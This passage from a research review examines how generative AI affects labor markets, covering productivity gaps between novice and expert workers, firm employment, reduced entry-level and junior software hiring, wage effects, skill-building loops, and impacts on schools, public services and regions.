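| Average with AI ÷ average without | 1.00 | 1.16 |

Inside the firm with AI, the expert's lead over the novice shrinks from 50 to 15 percent. But that firm's workers now resolve 16 percent more calls than the other firm's, whom they used to match. Across all four workers, the best worker's lead over the worst grows from 50 to 55 percent, because the worst is now the novice without AI. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, likewise warns against reading smaller gaps among AI users as a fall in inequality.

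### Gaps among workers who use AI

The best-known early evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,179 support agents who received an AI assistant at different times. The assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 14 percent on average (15 percent in the published version) and by 34 percent among novices. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

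The assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents, so beginners got those agents' methods from it. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in a university course, argues that AI narrows performance gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker workers lack, or when its output is reliably good. For example, inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. Gaps widened, or performance fell, when users had to judge the AI's output, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs did. Consultants using AI on a task beyond its abilities were correct less often than those working without it.

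Later trials complicate the early result. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people. Education still made a difference in a follow-up exercise without AI, so AI can narrow a gap in output without closing the gap in skill. Participants who relied heavily on AI did well on the first task even if they paid little attention to it, but only those who combined heavy use with close engagement did substantially better in the follow-up.

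Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. The model raised average performance. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or did worse. Giving participants diagrams of the subject's main concepts made results more equal, so some of the gap depends on how much structure an employer or teacher provides.

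Better models could also widen the gap between novices and experts after earlier ones narrowed it. Suppose an expert needs one hour to draft a report and one hour to do the analysis, while a novice needs two hours for the draft and three for the analysis. The novice takes 2.5 times as long. If AI drafts the report but the worker has to supervise it for an hour, the novice needs four hours and the expert two, so the novice takes only twice as long. If a better AI needs no supervision, only the analysis is left, and the novice takes three times as long. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) finds in a more general model that inequality often falls and then rises as a technology improves. The outcome depends on whether workers who are good at one task are also good at the others.

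### Total employment

Few firms using AI say it has changed how many people they employ. In the Census Bureau's supplement of November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 percent said it had raised their employment over the previous six months, and 2.0 percent said it had cut it. The other 95.7 percent reported no change. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the shares were similar two years earlier (2.8 and 2.6 percent) and that weighting firms by employment makes little difference.

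About 10 percent of firms that use AI said it had performed a task that an employee used to do. Among those firms, the share reporting that AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years. The higher figure is still only about 0.7 percent of all firms that use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more business functions are more likely to report job cuts.

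The Census question could easily miss a slowdown in hiring. A firm that hires two graduates but would have hired three without AI may report no change, because nobody lost a job. Executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey expected AI to reduce hiring of workers with college degrees by 0.8 percent, and of those without by 1.1 percent, over the following 12 months, according to Barrero and colleagues.

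Employment can also stay steady because opposing effects offset each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023 to identify which AI applications American firms had built and which tasks those applications resembled. To separate the effect of AI from firms' other advantages, they relied on differences in where firms had long recruited. Firms that had recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons unrelated to the firms' own prospects.

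An occupation whose average exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher lost about 14.5 percent of its share of the firm's jobs over five years. But a similar increase in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5 percent. If AI files an accountant's expense reports, the accountant can spend the time on work that AI can't do, but a support agent has no such work if AI can do every task in the job.

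Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people. After this growth, the best-paid and most AI-exposed jobs slightly increased their share of total employment. Food preparation and serving jobs lost share, even though AI could do little of the work, because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly. The data end in 2023 and mostly cover older kinds of AI.

### Entry-level jobs

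The clearest sign that generative AI may be reducing employment is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzed American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap has grown from 15 percent in July 2025 and comes from reduced hiring. Older workers show no comparable gap.

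The study does not claim that AI caused the shortfall. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations halves, from 18 to 9 points, when the comparison accounts for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. Education could be a separate cause or part of how AI affects jobs, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge schools teach. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in a large national government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

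Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found in Census Bureau records that early-career hiring fell fastest at the firms most exposed to AI. Higher interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses public survey data up to September 2026 and also finds the decline concentrated among the youngest workers, but the size of the decline depends on how researchers measure it.

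Because these comparisons rely on exposure, they can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring beginners were the ones using AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted generative AI. But it also cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release.

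In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records through December 2024. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. Hiring, departures and total pay didn't differ between the two groups either.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) has the strongest design. It covers 5,414 large firms that already used GitHub, a platform for storing and managing code. These firms review their GitHub contracts on dates set before GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, went on sale to businesses in January 2023. Buying Copilot was easier during a review, so the review date affected when a firm adopted it but had little to do with the firm's hiring plans.

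A year after their reviews, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. Most firms would have made the same choice about Copilot whatever their review date, which diluted the average effect. Among firms that adopted it because of the review, technical hiring fell by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. The firms did not lay off more people, and their technical headcount did not change noticeably within the year.

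Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, so ordinary budget cycles are unlikely to explain the drop in junior hiring. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but reporting such a drop is unlikely to help sell Copilot.

Raymond and Dillon also show why simpler studies conflict. Adopters had hired heavily in 2021, so comparing them before and after adoption makes Copilot seem to cut hiring by 5.1 percent and raise technical headcount by 1.8 percent. Monthly hiring rates also fell at firms that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7 percent in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. At least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 therefore had other causes.

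The Danish result is harder to account for because it also covers software developers. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot may change hiring less than buying a coding assistant for most of a technical department, and the Danish records end six months earlier. It is also possible that AI has cut junior hiring mainly in programming. Even in programming, the firms that cut hiring are only part of the market, and some rejected applicants may have found jobs at smaller companies.

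### Pay

The newest research on pay finds losses, while the employment data show little change. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares American occupations in knowledge-intensive industries before and after ChatGPT's release. The table shows how much pay fell in an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure relative to one at the 10th.

| Measure of pay | Relative change since 2022 |
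|---|---|
| Median wage, official survey, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Wages in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting wages, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting wages, junior positions, 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting wages, mid-level positions, 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting wages, senior positions, 2026 | −1.8% (not significant) |

Starting wages fell for junior workers of every age, including those over 40. Workers in exposed occupations also moved directly to another employer less often, by 2.8 percentage points a year, or nearly 29 percent of the earlier rate. Azar and colleagues think that fewer outside offers have let employers hold pay down without cutting jobs.

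The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate from official data shrinks by about three-quarters without the weights that make exposed and unexposed occupations more comparable. The starting wages are partly modeled, although the wages firms advertise also fell. Starting wages fell more overall than at any single level of seniority, so the overall fall may partly reflect a change in the mix of new positions.

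Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that base pay had followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, and they found no clear link between exposure and the trend in young recruits' starting pay. Their payroll records measure pay more directly but leave out bonuses and cover only one company's clients. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect of chatbot use on earnings larger than 2 percent in either direction. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but according to RFBerlin's summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they already did before ChatGPT.

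Some evidence suggests that workers with AI skills are pulling ahead of those without them. In the American data, workers who listed generative AI skills on their profiles started on wages 8 to 9 percent higher than those of comparable workers who didn't. Danish chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, and those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed workers. Both results could reflect the workers' ambition as much as any effect of AI.

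### Can the gap in skills sustain itself?

Workers can get better at using AI with practice, which makes it more useful to them. Suppose AI slows beginners down for the first five months and saves them time after that. One firm gives its recruits training and time to practice, so they keep using AI until it saves them time. At another firm, a recruit tries a chatbot twice, finds it slow and gives up. A year later, the first firm's recruits are skilled at using AI, and the other recruit can't easily show an employer the same skill.

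If the second recruit then moves to the first firm, she starts benefiting after only five months, so she is a late starter. But the gap lasts if firms hire only people who already have the skill, or if experienced users keep improving as fast as newcomers learn. It also shrinks if AI becomes easy enough to use without practice.

Researchers have measured parts of this loop. There is some evidence that use builds skill. The customer-support study found evidence that agents learned from the assistant, and Anthropic found that longer-standing users had more successful conversations. The follow-up exercise by Cruces and colleagues suggests that inattentive use builds much less skill. On the link from skill to use, Anand and Idan measured how much people gained, but not whether the less skilled gave up. Suh and Oh found that 36 percent of AI users in South Korea reported producing less, and about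 40 percent of those said they weren't yet used to the tools. Some of them may stop before they improve.

Workers use chatbots much more when their employers support it. In Denmark, 41 percent of workers whose employers offered no encouragement, tools or training had used a chatbot at work, compared with 93 percent of those whose employers offered all three. The shares using one daily were 7 and 28 percent. These figures compare workers in the same occupations with similar characteristics, but part of the gap may arise because workers who are keen to use chatbots choose employers that encourage it.

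The last part of the loop is mostly conjecture, because none of these studies follows people who began their careers in low-use workplaces for long enough to see whether they catch up. One reason they might not is that the firms where beginners could learn to program with AI appear to be offering them fewer coding jobs. At the firms that Raymond and Dillon studied, 72 percent of junior technical recruits went into coding-heavy jobs before Copilot, and adoption cut that share to 52 percent.

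After AI adoption, new hires into senior software roles had about 1.3 more years of experience. In South Korea, leading technology companies have stopped recruiting junior engineers in annual cohorts, and entry-level jobs made up only 4.4 percent of IT postings, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). Most workers in a survey described by WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* agreed that routine junior tasks build the skills for more advanced work. If AI does those tasks, even firms that use it heavily could run short of experienced staff, though AI may also teach beginners faster.

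### Schools, public services and places

There is little evidence on the wider social effects of AI, and the best of it concerns education. In an experiment by Bastani and coauthors, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 could get answers without working through the problems, and they learned less. Giving every student a chatbot could therefore equalize homework marks while leaving some students further behind in exams. Structured materials made results more equal in Anand and Idan's trial, so schools whose teachers have time to design them may be better able to limit these gaps.

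AI also creates work for schools that haven't chosen to use it. Ten percent of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot said AI had created new work for them, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. A school with little time or money for AI gets this work without the time savings.

Public services may lag in using AI because their staff get less support. Private employers in Denmark were about 4 percentage points more likely than public ones to encourage staff to use chatbots, and German public-sector workers were less likely to get AI tools from their employers. These figures don't show whether patients or benefit claimants get slower or worse service as a result.

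AI use is already concentrated in cities and college towns, and Hampole and colleagues find that firms adopting AI grow faster, so jobs could become concentrated in the same places. That would hurt areas with few such firms even if AI replaced no workers there. However, the studies of hiring and pay compare occupations and firms rather than towns, so they don't test this. Raymond and Dillon checked whether Copilot led firms to move engineering jobs to India, their main offshore hub, and found no such shift. If anything, hiring slowed more in India than in the firms' home countries.
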